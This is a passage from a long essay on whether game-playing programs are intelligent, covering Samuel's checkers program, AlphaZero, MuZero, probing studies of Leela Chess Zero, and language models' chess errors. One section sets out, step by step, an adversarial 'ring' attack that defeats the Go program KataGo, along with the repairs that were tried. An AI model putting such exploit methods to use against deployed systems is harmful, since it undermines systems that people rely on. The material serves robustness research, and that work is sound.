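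This is a problem for Dennett. Berliner and Day did what his stance recommends and treated their opponent as a player with a plan. In a sense this worked, because the table always defended as if it badly wanted to survive. If successful prediction is enough for beliefs and desires, then the table has beliefs and desires, though it is only a list of four million moves. Dennett could accept that, or could say that the table has only a trace of belief because it can do so little. Those who find either answer absurd will agree with Block that the process that produces the moves matters.

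Thompson's table is also a stranger case than the one Block imagined. Block's programmers thought of every witty reply, so they deserved credit for the machine's wit. No one thought of the moves in Thompson's table, which came from a mechanical calculation and baffled people who had played chess all their lives. The programmer deserves credit for the method, but the individual moves don't reflect anyone's intelligence.

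### Storage and calculation

A lookup table is only one way to play an ending perfectly. Van Emden and Vellino compare four kinds of program for king and queen against king and rook, all of which could make equally good moves:

| Program | What it stores | What it has to calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | A move for every position | Almost nothing |
| Full search | Little beyond the rules | Every line to the end of the game |
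| Rules for moves | Features that pick out groups of positions, with a move for each group | Which group a position belongs to |
| Rules for subgoals | Features that pick out groups of positions, with a subgoal for each group | A short search for a way to reach the subgoal |

The full table uses the most memory and the full search uses the most processing. The other two programs use moderate amounts of both, and van Emden and Vellino argue that programs like these would be the cheapest to run if memory and processors were priced in an ideal market. These two programs also contain something like concepts. A rule that directs the program toward a subgoal can explain a move, for example by showing that White is trying to drive the king to the edge. On this account, concepts are partly a way to reduce the cost of memory and processing.

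The computer scientist Donald Michie had called the middle of this range, between a full table and a full search, the *human window*. A person could follow a full table without learning why its moves work, and could understand a full search but never finish it. People can both understand and carry out the programs inside the window. Van Emden and Vellino agree with Searle that looking up a move involves no thought. They disagree with him about the programs in the window, which have explanatory features that they consider necessary but not sufficient for thought.

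The distinction is useful, but it depends on what humans can understand. A Martian's chess might be full of concepts that no human could grasp. If we can understand a program's ideas, that is good evidence that it has them, but our failure to understand a program is poor evidence that it has none.

We can't infer how a program works from its perfect play in a small chess ending, because a table can hold the whole answer. For the full game, Van Emden and Vellino use an estimate of 10<sup>50</sup> positions, and at ten bytes each a complete table would take up 10<sup>42</sup> gigabytes. Any machine that plays the whole game well must therefore work out many of its moves. Success in a larger domain is better evidence that a program is doing something other than lookup, but it doesn't establish that the program is thinking, since a broad search would also explain the success.

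Newell and Simon proposed a standard that would exclude the tables. They wrote that the task of intelligence is to avert the exponential explosion of search, in which every extra step multiplies the work. Block pointed out that this standard concedes his point, because it makes intelligence depend on what happens inside the machine. He also found it ambiguous. If intelligence means avoiding the explosion altogether, people may not be intelligent, since the brain may only postpone it long enough to be useful. If postponing it is enough, some of his lookup machines might qualify. Deep Blue only postponed it. Pruning let it search deeper, but each further ply still multiplied the number of positions.

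### Whether intelligence has to be flexible

McDermott and Hauser assume that something can be intelligent in one domain and no other. Some philosophers think this hardly makes sense, because they take intelligence to be the ability to cope when things change. The strength of their objection depends on how much change an intelligent thing must be able to cope with.

Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) contrasts habits, in which each performance copies the last, with intelligent practices, in which people adjust what they do based on earlier performances and are still learning. Ryle imagines a drunkard at a chessboard who happens to make the one move that wrecks his opponent's plans. Spectators attribute the move to luck if his other moves make no sense and he wouldn't play it again in the same situation or be able to explain it.

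Ryle's test allows for narrow intelligence. A person can play chess intelligently, whatever they are like at everything else, because only variation within the game matters. Deep Blue passes much of the test. Its good moves weren't flukes, and it could respond sensibly to positions that had never occurred before. It does badly on learning, because its programmers made most of the improvements between its two matches with Kasparov. A chess program that learned from its games would not have this shortcoming.

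Dimitri Coelho Mollo (2022), in *Intelligent Behaviour*, asks for more. He calls a system intelligent if its behavior is, often enough:

- general, meaning appropriate in a variety of circumstances
- flexible, so that it changes suitably when circumstances are new or uncertain
- directed at goals that the system plausibly has
- adaptive, in that past experience improves it

Something that behaves well in only one kind of task, such as recognizing objects in pictures, isn't general enough to count as intelligent. Coelho Mollo says that the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo may show "pointillist" rationality, choosing excellent moves within one narrow domain, without being intelligent.

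He doesn't claim that "intelligent at one thing only" is a contradiction. He offers scientists a working description of intelligence and says that its boundaries are vague. He rejects a more liberal view, on which nearly everything that behaves suitably has a little intelligence, because researchers already call the simple cases "cognition" and have no use for a second word.

His description handles differences of degree less well. He allows that some intelligent behavior is confined to a limited though broad area, such as finding one's way around. If navigation is broad enough, it isn't obvious why chess is too narrow, given its enormous variety of positions. The best answer is probably that a traveller may meet a flood, a locked gate or a misleading sign that nobody listed in advance, whereas the rules of chess cover everything a player can meet. *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through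 the lens of accurate prediction* (Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens, 2025) makes that difference central, at least for living things, by describing intelligent behavior as adaptive control in changing environments with limited information. In chess, both players can see the whole board, and the rules stay the same.

Coelho Mollo replies to Block that the imaginary talking machine can't exist, and that a working description can fail in contrived cases and still be valuable. That reply doesn't work for endgame tables, which do exist. His description still excludes them because they are narrow and don't learn from experience, but the same two things count against Deep Blue. Because the description is based only on behavior, it can't distinguish a machine that works out its moves from one that looks them up.

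Luciano Floridi goes further in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), arguing that engineers have built machines that act successfully without any intelligence. They often do this by adapting the surroundings to suit a simple machine. A dishwasher, for example, cleans plates in a box with spinning jets of water, so no robot has to scrub them at a sink. Chess needs little such adaptation because its rules already exclude everything that might confuse a machine.

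This is a good description of how a machine can win at chess while being helpless at everything else. It counts against the machine's intelligence only if intelligence requires understanding, or something else beyond successful action. Someone who thinks finding strong moves in unfamiliar positions is a small piece of intelligence can accept everything Floridi says about dishwashers.

### Facts and words

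Some of these disagreements would continue even if everyone stopped using the word "intelligent". McDermott and his opponents, for example, differ over what goes on in a grandmaster's head. He suspects it would look as mechanical as Deep Blue's search if we could see it, and psychologists and neuroscientists can investigate whether he is right.

Block's distinction is also factual, because how a machine produces its moves affects what it will do next, and this can be tested. A lookup table and a search program can make identical moves in the endgame of king and queen against king and rook. If one pawn is added, the search program can still play, though perhaps less well, while the table has no entry for the position and can't move.

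Searle's dispute with Kurzweil and Moravec is also about a fact, if there is a fact about whether anything in the machine understands. But they can't agree on what would count as evidence, so more chess won't settle the dispute. Searle held that once we know a computer works by shuffling symbols, its behavior is no evidence of consciousness. He also admitted that he couldn't prove the computer wasn't conscious, any more than he could prove that his chair wasn't.

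McDermott and Coelho Mollo, by contrast, disagree mainly about how to use the word "intelligence". Both think that Deep Blue chose excellent moves and was useless outside chess. McDermott calls that a little intelligence, while Coelho Mollo would keep the word for something broader. There can be good reasons to prefer one usage, such as Coelho Mollo's point about what scientists need, but no experiment on Deep Blue could show that either man was mistaken. They would disagree about the facts only if one expected Deep Blue to cope with something the other didn't, such as a board with an extra row of squares.

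## How programs learn a game by playing themselves

Shannon complained that his chess machine would not learn from its mistakes. Within a decade, Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a checkers program that did. The simpler rules of checkers let him concentrate on the learning. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he reported that after 8 to 10 hours of play on the computer, a program could play better than the person who wrote it. Some of that play was *self-play*, in which a program improves by playing against versions of itself.

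### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel's program searched ahead and chose its moves by minimax, as Shannon had proposed. One version learned by rote, storing positions from its games along with the scores its search had computed for them. If a line in a three-ply search ended at a stored position, the stored score already took account of three more plies, so the program was in effect looking six plies ahead. It could then store the new score and build on it in a later game.

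This version needed what Samuel called a sense of direction. With two kings against one, almost every move preserves the win, so a program that checks only whether it can still win may never finish the game. Samuel solved this by scoring a distant win slightly lower than a near one. With about 53,000 stored positions, the program opened well and recognized most won and lost endings, but its middle game had not improved much.

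Another version learned general rules. Its evaluation function added up 16 features of the position, drawn from a list of 38 that Samuel had supplied, and the program learned how much weight to give each. After each move, it compared its earlier score for the position with a new score based on searching further ahead. If the new score was higher, the earlier one had been too low, so the program gave more weight to the features that had counted in its favor and less to those that had counted against it. From time to time it dropped the least useful feature and tried another from the list.

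Samuel split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta, so that it could play itself. Alpha adjusted its evaluation function after every move, while Beta kept the same one for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's function. If Alpha lost three times, Samuel assumed it was on the wrong track and had the program set the largest weight in Alpha's function to zero. After early trouble with erratic learning, Samuel ran a new series in which Alpha won 18 of the first 28 games, lost four and drew six. Learning general rules produced a good middle game but weak openings, the reverse of what rote learning had done.

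Samuel did not let the program change how it scored one feature, its lead in pieces over its opponent. This feature set the program's goal. If he had reversed its sign, the program would have played to lose its pieces, and learning would have made it better at losing them. The fixed feature also blocked a shortcut. The program learned by making its early scores agree with its later ones, and without the fixed feature it could have done that perfectly by scoring something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board.

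In 1962 the program won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as one of the country's foremost players. The computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, quoted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, considers that description absurd. Nealey had not yet won the Connecticut championship, and he lost through an elementary blunder. He won one game of the rematch the next year and drew the other five. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world title and lost all eight.

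### The long gap before AlphaZero

Chess programmers were slow to follow Samuel. In *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (1991), Levinson, Hsu and colleagues called the lack of machine learning the field's most obvious gap. Hsu, who later helped build Deep Blue, complained that human experts had brought their prejudices into the evaluation function of an earlier machine, Deep Thought. Levinson described Morph, a program that learned patterns from its own games and had to learn the values of the pieces for itself.

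Meep, one of the later programs that learned to play well, started with random weights and, after playing against itself, won 13 of 15 games against international masters. Like Samuel's program, though, it could only weigh features that people had chosen. Samuel had wanted his program to invent its own features but knew no satisfactory way to make it do so. He had considered a randomly connected network that learned from reward and punishment, but the networks of the 1950s were far too small.

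### How AlphaZero works

By the 2010s, neural networks were big enough for DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, to use them in AlphaGo, which learned from human games before it began playing itself. Its successor, AlphaZero, used no human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues described it in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018). They trained it separately on chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, starting from random play each time.

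A *neural network* turns one set of numbers into another through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its output depends on many weights, which are adjusted during training. AlphaZero's network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move, which serves as a first guess about what to play. It also produces a value for the position, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

AlphaZero improves by repeating a cycle:

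1. From the current position, the program explores the game tree 800 times, guided by the network.
2. It picks a move, favoring the ones it explored most.
3. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and records a loss as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1.
4. Training adjusts the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its values closer to the results. The next games use the adjusted network.

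The search is a *Monte Carlo tree search*. Each exploration starts at the current position and follows one line of play until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. The network gives that position a value, and the program averages the value into its estimate for every move along the line. At each step on the way down, it follows the move with the highest score according to this rule:

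Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value that the search has found for the move, and P is the probability that the network gave it. N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant. Everything after Q is a bonus for exploring, which is large when P is high and the search has rarely tried the move, and shrinks as n grows.

Suppose c is 1.5 and the search has visited a position 35 times, trying two moves:

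| Move | Q | P | n | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.6 | 30 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The network gave A a high probability, so the search tried it first and most often. B has done better than expected, so the search explores B next. If that visit finds a value of only 0.05, B's average falls to about 0.13 and its score to about 0.26, and the search returns to A.

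AlphaZero averages many values from its search tree, whereas Deep Blue's minimax passed a single value up the tree. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), an earlier paper on the program, Silver, Hubert and colleagues explained that averaging suits a neural network because it allows many of the errors in the network's evaluations to cancel out. Minimax tends to carry the largest errors up to the root.

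After the game, training tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

The first part compares v, the network's value for a position, with z, the final result. If the network valued a position at 0.2, this part is 0.64 if the player went on to win and 1.44 if the player lost. The second part compares p, the network's probability for each move, with π, the share of the search's visits that the move received. If the network gave a sacrifice a 10% chance and the search spent 60% of its visits on it, training raises the 10%. (The full formula also has a small penalty for large weights.)

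The network gradually learns to predict immediately what the search needed 800 explorations to find. The next search starts from this better prediction and can find an even better move.

### Training and results

Training AlphaZero for chess took about nine hours. It used 5,000 of Google's specialized processors to play the games and 16 newer ones to adjust the network. According to the 2017 paper, the program played 44 million games against itself. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many.

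After four hours of training, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the computer chess champion of 2016, in games with one second per move. The fully trained program then played Stockfish 1,000 times with three hours per game, winning 155, losing six and drawing the rest. It also won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, a champion shogi program, and 61% against AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned Go by self-play.

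AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. Silver and colleagues suggest that the network let it concentrate on the most promising lines, and they call this a more humanlike way to search. That is true only by comparison with other programs, since AlphaZero would examine nearly 11 million positions in three minutes, far more than any person could. The two programs also ran on different kinds of hardware, so we can't tell from the position counts which did more computing.

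### Learning the rules as well

AlphaZero's search relied on the rules of the game to work out what position a move would lead to, which moves were legal and when the game was over. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a program whose search uses a learned model for all three instead.

MuZero converts the position into a set of numbers whose meaning nobody has specified. From these numbers and a possible move, it predicts the next set of numbers, which it uses to estimate move probabilities and a value. It is trained only to predict moves, values and rewards accurately, so the numbers don't have to describe the board as long as they contain what it needs to choose a move.

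MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and set a record across 57 Atari video games. Its learned model was less reliable in the Atari games than in Go. In Go, MuZero played better when it had up to a hundred times as long to search as in training, but in the Atari games it stopped improving after about 100 explorations per move.

Schrittwieser and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that MuZero needed no knowledge of the rules. The program received a list of the legal moves in the current position on the board, and it needed an outside system to enforce the rules and report who had won. It learned for itself how to predict the consequences of its moves.

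### What the networks learned

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero's network. They chose concepts that ordinary chess programs calculate, such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). For each concept, they trained a *probe*, a simple formula for estimating the concept from the activity in one layer of the network. They did this for every layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training.

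The probes recovered many concepts more accurately from the network's inner layers than from its description of the board, so the network was computing something relevant to them. Early in training, its evaluations depended mainly on which pieces each side had. King safety and mobility became important much later. The concepts developed in a very similar way in a second training run, which suggests that they arise from the game itself.

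But a probe can show that information is present without showing that the network uses it. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that they measured correlation, not causation.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, went further by interfering with the network in Leela Chess Zero, a program similar to AlphaZero. They wanted to know whether the network had learned to look ahead or relied entirely on rules of thumb about the current position. They studied it with the program's search switched off. The network alone had a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

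In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. A network that looks ahead should need information about h4 to find the knight move. Leela processes information separately for each square, so the researchers could replace its activity for one square with activity from a slightly altered position. They chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on a weaker network.

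Interfering with the square where the player's next move would land had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the one where the first move landed, even the most important of the other squares mattered much less. The team also found a component that often carried information from the later move's square back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in that component to zero had an effect at least as large as cutting the probability from 50% to 18%. A probe could identify the player's best next move with 92% accuracy.

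This is good evidence that Leela can look ahead, but not that it usually does. Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela could solve and a weaker version could not. Most involved an immediate capture on the square where the first move landed, often because the player had sacrificed a piece there. The results were weaker for the rest.

Later work supports both the finding and the caution. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that Leela could process information about positions up to seven plies ahead and consider more than one line, though this varied greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that preferences the network has learned can override its look-ahead. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes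 a rule of thumb in a small chess network, Maia-3, in which one component helps to suppress aimless knight moves.

The same paper describes an experiment that bears on Searle's chess room. Adam Karvonen studied Chess-GPT, a network trained only on written lists of moves, and found that it represented the board and used that representation in its computations. The lists did not explain that the symbols referred to pieces on squares. Searle could still deny that the network understood chess, but he would find it harder to say that its symbols were about chess only because the programmers used them that way.

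Networks also contain chess ideas that people had not thought of. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero without starting from a list of human ones. They checked that each concept carried useful information by teaching it to another AI system, and that it was new by comparing AlphaZero's games with human games. Four of the world's top grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated the concepts, to confirm that people could understand and apply them. Four is a small sample, but few people play well enough to take part.

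### Whether AlphaGo had insight

AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol astonished professional players. Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* had raised the possibility in 1960 that learning machines would develop strategies that baffled their programmers. Many people called AlphaGo creative, but a move can surprise everyone without being insightful, as the defensive moves from Thompson's endgame table showed.

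The philosopher Marta Halina used a stricter test in *Insightful Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Psychologists who study animals look for the ability to solve a new problem by working through possibilities mentally instead of trying them out physically. Halina argues that AlphaGo does something like this, because its tree search builds and compares scenarios before it moves. But she finds that it lacks *domain generality*, another important feature of creative problem solving. AlphaGo could use its search only on Go, whereas an animal with insight can apply that ability to different kinds of problem.

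Halina's analysis supports a version of the limited-scope claim, since AlphaGo has one ingredient of insight, scenario building, within Go and nothing outside it. But Deep Blue also worked through possibilities before moving. If that is enough for scenario building, AlphaGo would have had this ingredient without learning, though learning may have made its scenarios better. Another objection is that programmers wrote AlphaGo's search and gave it a perfect simulator, whereas a chimpanzee has to learn how boxes and sticks behave. This objection is weaker against MuZero, which learned its own model of the game, or against Leela's network, which learned to look ahead without being programmed to.

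### What self-play changes

Chollet's objection that the intelligence may belong to the engineers is strong against Deep Blue, which had hand-tuned patterns and prepared openings. AlphaZero had neither. DeepMind's engineers did not program in the importance of king safety, and they could not have supplied the concepts it learned that no human player had.

Writing the learning method isn't enough to give engineers the credit for everything a program learns with it. If it were, no human would be intelligent, because people don't design their own brains. We don't credit a grandmaster's skill to evolution or to a chess teacher.

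However, nobody wrote the moves in Thompson's endgame table either, so a machine isn't intelligent just because nobody wrote its skill into it. Unlike the table, AlphaZero's and Leela's networks have to handle new positions, and they do so using information about things like king safety and, at least in Leela's case, future moves. These findings about the networks support the limited-scope claim better than AlphaZero's 155 wins do.

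Ryle's requirement that an intelligent player should still be learning is harder to satisfy. AlphaZero learned a great deal in training, but its network didn't change during the match with Stockfish. It couldn't learn from a game it lost, so Shannon's complaint still applied after training.

The general claim gets less support from this. DeepMind used the same method for chess, shogi and Go, a kind of generality that Deep Blue lacked, but it had to train a new network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess or shogi can't play Go well.

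People still supplied what makes the domain bounded. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules, a description of the board as a grid and a way of encoding every possible move. They also decided how long a game could last before it counted as a draw and, most importantly, that a win was worth +1 and a loss −1. AlphaZero then developed intermediate goals, such as keeping its king safe, that Shannon would have had to write himself. In that limited sense, it learned part of its motivation.

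AlphaZero's designers chose its final goal. If they had swapped the numbers for a win and a loss, it would presumably have learned to lose just as expertly, like Samuel's program with its piece count reversed. Even with the usual goal, AlphaZero plays for something slightly different from what people do. Schut and colleagues list motivation among the differences between AlphaZero and the grandmasters, because AlphaZero was trained to evaluate positions as if both sides play perfectly. A grandmaster may prefer a slightly worse move if it sets a problem that a tired opponent is likely to get wrong.

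## What happens when the rules, the opponent or the task changes

AlphaZero learned chess under fixed rules, playing only against versions of itself. A player who understands a game should also be able to cope with an unusual opponent, an unfamiliar position or a slightly different rule.

Changing the conditions can distinguish players that make the same moves for different reasons. For example, adding a pawn to a chess endgame can take it outside the positions stored in an endgame table, while a search program can still look for a move. In the video game Pong, each side moves a paddle up and down to hit a ball back. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball, so a program learning to play against it can succeed by tracking either the ball or the other paddle. Because the score is no guide to which one the program tracks, a tester can freeze the other paddle and see whether the program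 still follows the ball.

A change can also make a game harder, and failing at a harder game doesn't show that a player misunderstood the original. The most informative experiments therefore make the game easier, or keep the rules and change only the opponent.

### Anti-computer play

In the 1990s, strong chess players developed tactics against computers. They exploited the horizon effect by building up small advantages that would matter only beyond the depth of the program's search. They also avoided exchanging pieces, because a program can search deeper when there are fewer moves to consider.

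In his 1997 match against Deep Blue, Kasparov chose unusual openings so that the machine couldn't rely on its prepared moves, but the plan backfired. He wrote afterwards that playing anti-computer chess had also meant playing anti-Kasparov chess, since the style wasn't his own. The board game Arimaa was designed to be hard for search programs by allowing four actions per turn, but a program beat top human players in 2015.

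### Altered video games

A program that learns from reward may learn something other than what its designers intended. *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) tested for this in Breakout, a game in which the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The researchers trained A3C, a widely used learning program, on the standard game and then gave it altered versions with no further training. They also tested their own program, the Schema Network, after training it on a smaller version of the game. The Schema Network learns rules of cause and effect about objects and plans backward from the reward.

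| Change to the game | A3C, given the picture | A3C, given the picture and the objects | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Bricks that reappear in random places | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls to juggle and no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The Schema Network averaged 36.3 on the standard game, so moving the paddle didn't lower its score. Kansky and colleagues gave no standard score for A3C, so we can't tell how much its score fell. Still, a player who understood that the paddle steers the ball should not average close to zero because the paddle has moved up a little. The Schema Network had the advantage of receiving a list of objects instead of having to find them in the picture, but A3C still did poorly when it got similar information.

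The problem persisted eight years later. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, altered Atari games by overwriting the console's memory during play. One alteration freezes the opposing paddle in Pong whenever the ball heads toward the learning program. Another stops all traffic in Freeway, a game about getting a chicken across a road. The programs had trained on 200 million frames of each original game, or more than 900 hours of play.

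About 130 people also took part. Each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played an altered version for 15. People did better on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard programs, lost more than half its performance in ten of them. Programs that first pick out the objects on the screen were more robust, and one type lost less than 30% in nine games.

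This comparison somewhat favors people. They had more practice by the time they reached the altered game and could keep learning as they played it, whereas the programs had stopped learning. People also knew what roads and cars were. In Ms. Pac-Man, which was altered by changing the maze, people also got worse, though less than the programs did. But none of this explains why the programs did so much worse at games that had become easier.

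### The ring in Go

Mediocre play can't explain every such failure. KataGo, an open-source program that learns Go in much the same way as AlphaZero, plays far better than any human, but it has a weakness that can be explained with only a few rules of Go.

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of the same color connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points beside a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces is permanently safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

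The attack on KataGo works like this:

1. The attacker places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's stones join up to form a ring.
2. The attacker surrounds the ring from the outside.
3. The attacker fills the ring's liberties one at a time. A human player would count them, notice the danger and save the ring.
4. KataGo plays elsewhere as if the ring were safe. It often puts its chance of winning above 99% until a move before it loses the whole ring.

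In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found this attack by training a second program, the adversary, rather than devising it themselves. The adversary played repeatedly against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions. The researchers could see what KataGo's network would do in any position but not its internal weights. The first adversary won by getting KataGo to end the game too soon. When they blocked that method and trained again, they got the ring attack, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training.

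The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a KataGo that explored the game tree 4,096 times per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. With ten million explorations per move, which take more than an hour, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet amateurs beat the adversary. A Go expert on the team learned the attack by studying the adversary's games, then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would normally make winning hopeless.

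KataGo's developer, David Wu, has suggested an explanation. The network passes information from each point on the board to its neighbors, and it may add up a group's liberties as it does so. That works for a group that doesn't form a ring, but around a ring the network could count the same liberties repeatedly. Large rings are rare in ordinary games, so training would seldom have penalized the mistake.

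Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. KataGo's developers had already tried one of them, adding ring positions to its training games. Tseng and colleagues also put KataGo through nine rounds of training against ever newer attackers. Finally, they built a Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network that doesn't rely on passing information from neighbor to neighbor. They then trained new attackers against each program. One attacker beat KataGo's December 2023 version by tricking it into giving away two stones, but most of the attacks that worked reliably used rings. With 65,536 explorations per move, the repaired programs fared as follows:

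| Repair | Games lost to a new ring attack |
|---|---|
| Ring positions added to training (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds against new attackers | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The last result is evidence against blaming KataGo's type of network, though rings may still be too rare in self-play for either type to learn about them properly. The middle result is better evidence about understanding. People see the new ring attacks as slight variations on the old one and find them no harder to answer. The repaired program could nearly always beat the attackers it had trained against, but it hadn't learned the general rule that a ring needs liberties like any other group.

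The repairs made attacks harder, and more searching by KataGo made them succeed less often. *Beyond the Board*, by the research group FAR.AI, describes an attack on the December 2023 version that won 65% of games when KataGo made 4,096 explorations per move, but only 27% when it made 65,536. Versions newer than the May 2024 one may be safer still.

A self-taught program can also go wrong in ordinary play. In Chomp, players take turns biting pieces out of a rectangular bar of chocolate, and whoever eats the poisoned corner square loses. On a square bar, the first player can easily win by eating everything except the two edges that meet at the poisoned corner, then copying the opponent's bites on the other edge. This method fails on a bar with one extra column because the edges are unequal. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) reports that AlphaZero matched perfect play on every winning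 turn on 9×9 and 10×10 bars, but found the reference move only 60.9% of the time on a 9×10 bar and 47.4% on a 10×11 bar. Its perfect record on square bars was therefore a poor guide to how well it could play Chomp in general.

### Language models at a strange board

*Language models*, neural networks trained to predict text, can play some chess although nobody designed them for it. Their training text includes a great deal about the game, so it is hard to know whether they work out their moves or reproduce them from that text.

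In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested two language models on three sets of 500 positions. One set came from openings that masters have played at least 1,000 times, another from ten random moves by each side, and the third from placing pieces on the board at random. The models were Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, tested in March 2026 with as little reasoning as each allowed. Newer models have since overtaken both. Gemini proposed illegal moves in 0.2% of the positions from common openings and 51.6% of those with randomly placed pieces. Claude's rate rose from 2.2% to 72.0%, but that includes some badly written answers, which were also counted as illegal.

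Scattered positions may be harder to play well, so weaker moves would not have proved much. Illegal moves are better evidence, because a knight moves the same way in every position. Leela Chess Zero made no illegal moves in the same test, but it chooses only from a list of legal ones.

More reasoning helped a great deal but did not remove the difference between familiar and scattered positions. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 lost on average about an eighth of a pawn per move in familiar positions and three pawns per move in scattered ones, counting an illegal move as a loss of ten pawns.

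Pleiss and colleagues had no human players for comparison. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) includes them, although its positions are less strange because they come from simulated games that begin with random moves. Five experienced players each tried about 20 puzzles and solved between 40% and 75% of them. When the test came out in December 2025, no leading model had reached 40%.

Changing a rule tests whether a model can follow an instruction over a habit. In atomic chess, a capture sets off an explosion that also removes nearby pieces. For *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti picked 200 positions in which the best move in ordinary chess is a terrible blunder under the atomic rule. In these positions, the moves Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 chose reduced their chance of winning by 2.1 to 4.6 times as much under the atomic rule as under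 ordinary rules.

The models used the new rule, since their performance collapsed when the researchers left it out of the instructions. They did less badly in positions that had not been picked as traps, where the effect was hidden. *Atomic Chess Reveals Compositional Reasoning Failures in LLMs*, a companion paper by Co and Konuganti, reports the oddest errors. A model would sometimes work out that a move was bad under the atomic rule and then play it anyway.

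### The same test on people

Human experts also struggle when the pieces are scattered. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon gave de Groot's memory test to a master, a good club player and a beginner, showing them each position for five seconds. With positions from real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces were scattered randomly, the master did no better than the beginner. In later experiments, strong players kept a small advantage with random positions, but most of a master's memory for chess depends on familiar patterns.

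Chess skill is also a fairly weak guide to a person's other abilities. In 2016 Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues combined 19 studies with about 1,800 participants and found a correlation of 0.24 between chess skill and fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, so differences in one account for about 6% of the differences in the other. The correlation was 0.32 among young players and 0.11 among adults.

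Learning chess doesn't seem to make people much better at anything else. In 2016, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed 24 studies of chess lessons and found that children who took the lessons improved at mathematics, reading and other skills by about a third of a standard deviation more than children who didn't. But hardly any of the studies gave the other children a different new activity, so the gains could have come from novelty or extra attention. When Sala and Gobet later compared chess with other games, they found no clear benefit for mathematics. An English trial of about 4,000 pupils in 100 schools, published in 2016, found no effect on mathematics a year after the lessons ended.

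The low correlation is compatible with Chollet's view that chess skill in a person is evidence of general abilities, because a correlation measures only differences between people. General abilities that every player shares could be essential to learning chess without affecting the correlation. Similarly, every runner needs lungs, but having them doesn't predict who will win a race.

A chess player's skill is narrow, but they adapt it to a new rule using those shared abilities, which are broader. A club player can understand atomic chess within minutes, ask whether the capturing piece explodes too, and start playing legal moves. They will probably play badly at first and fall into some of the same traps as Claude and GPT-5.4.

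AlphaZero cannot use an explanation. Its programmers could put the atomic rule into its simulator, and its search would then follow the rule, but its network would keep judging positions by ordinary chess until they retrained it. Language models are closer to people because they can read the new rule and partly apply it. People can learn the rule from a few minutes of explanation partly because they already have years of experience with games, rules and explosions.

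### Whether a blind spot refutes understanding

KataGo's trouble with rings suggests an argument that it doesn't understand Go, however many games it wins:

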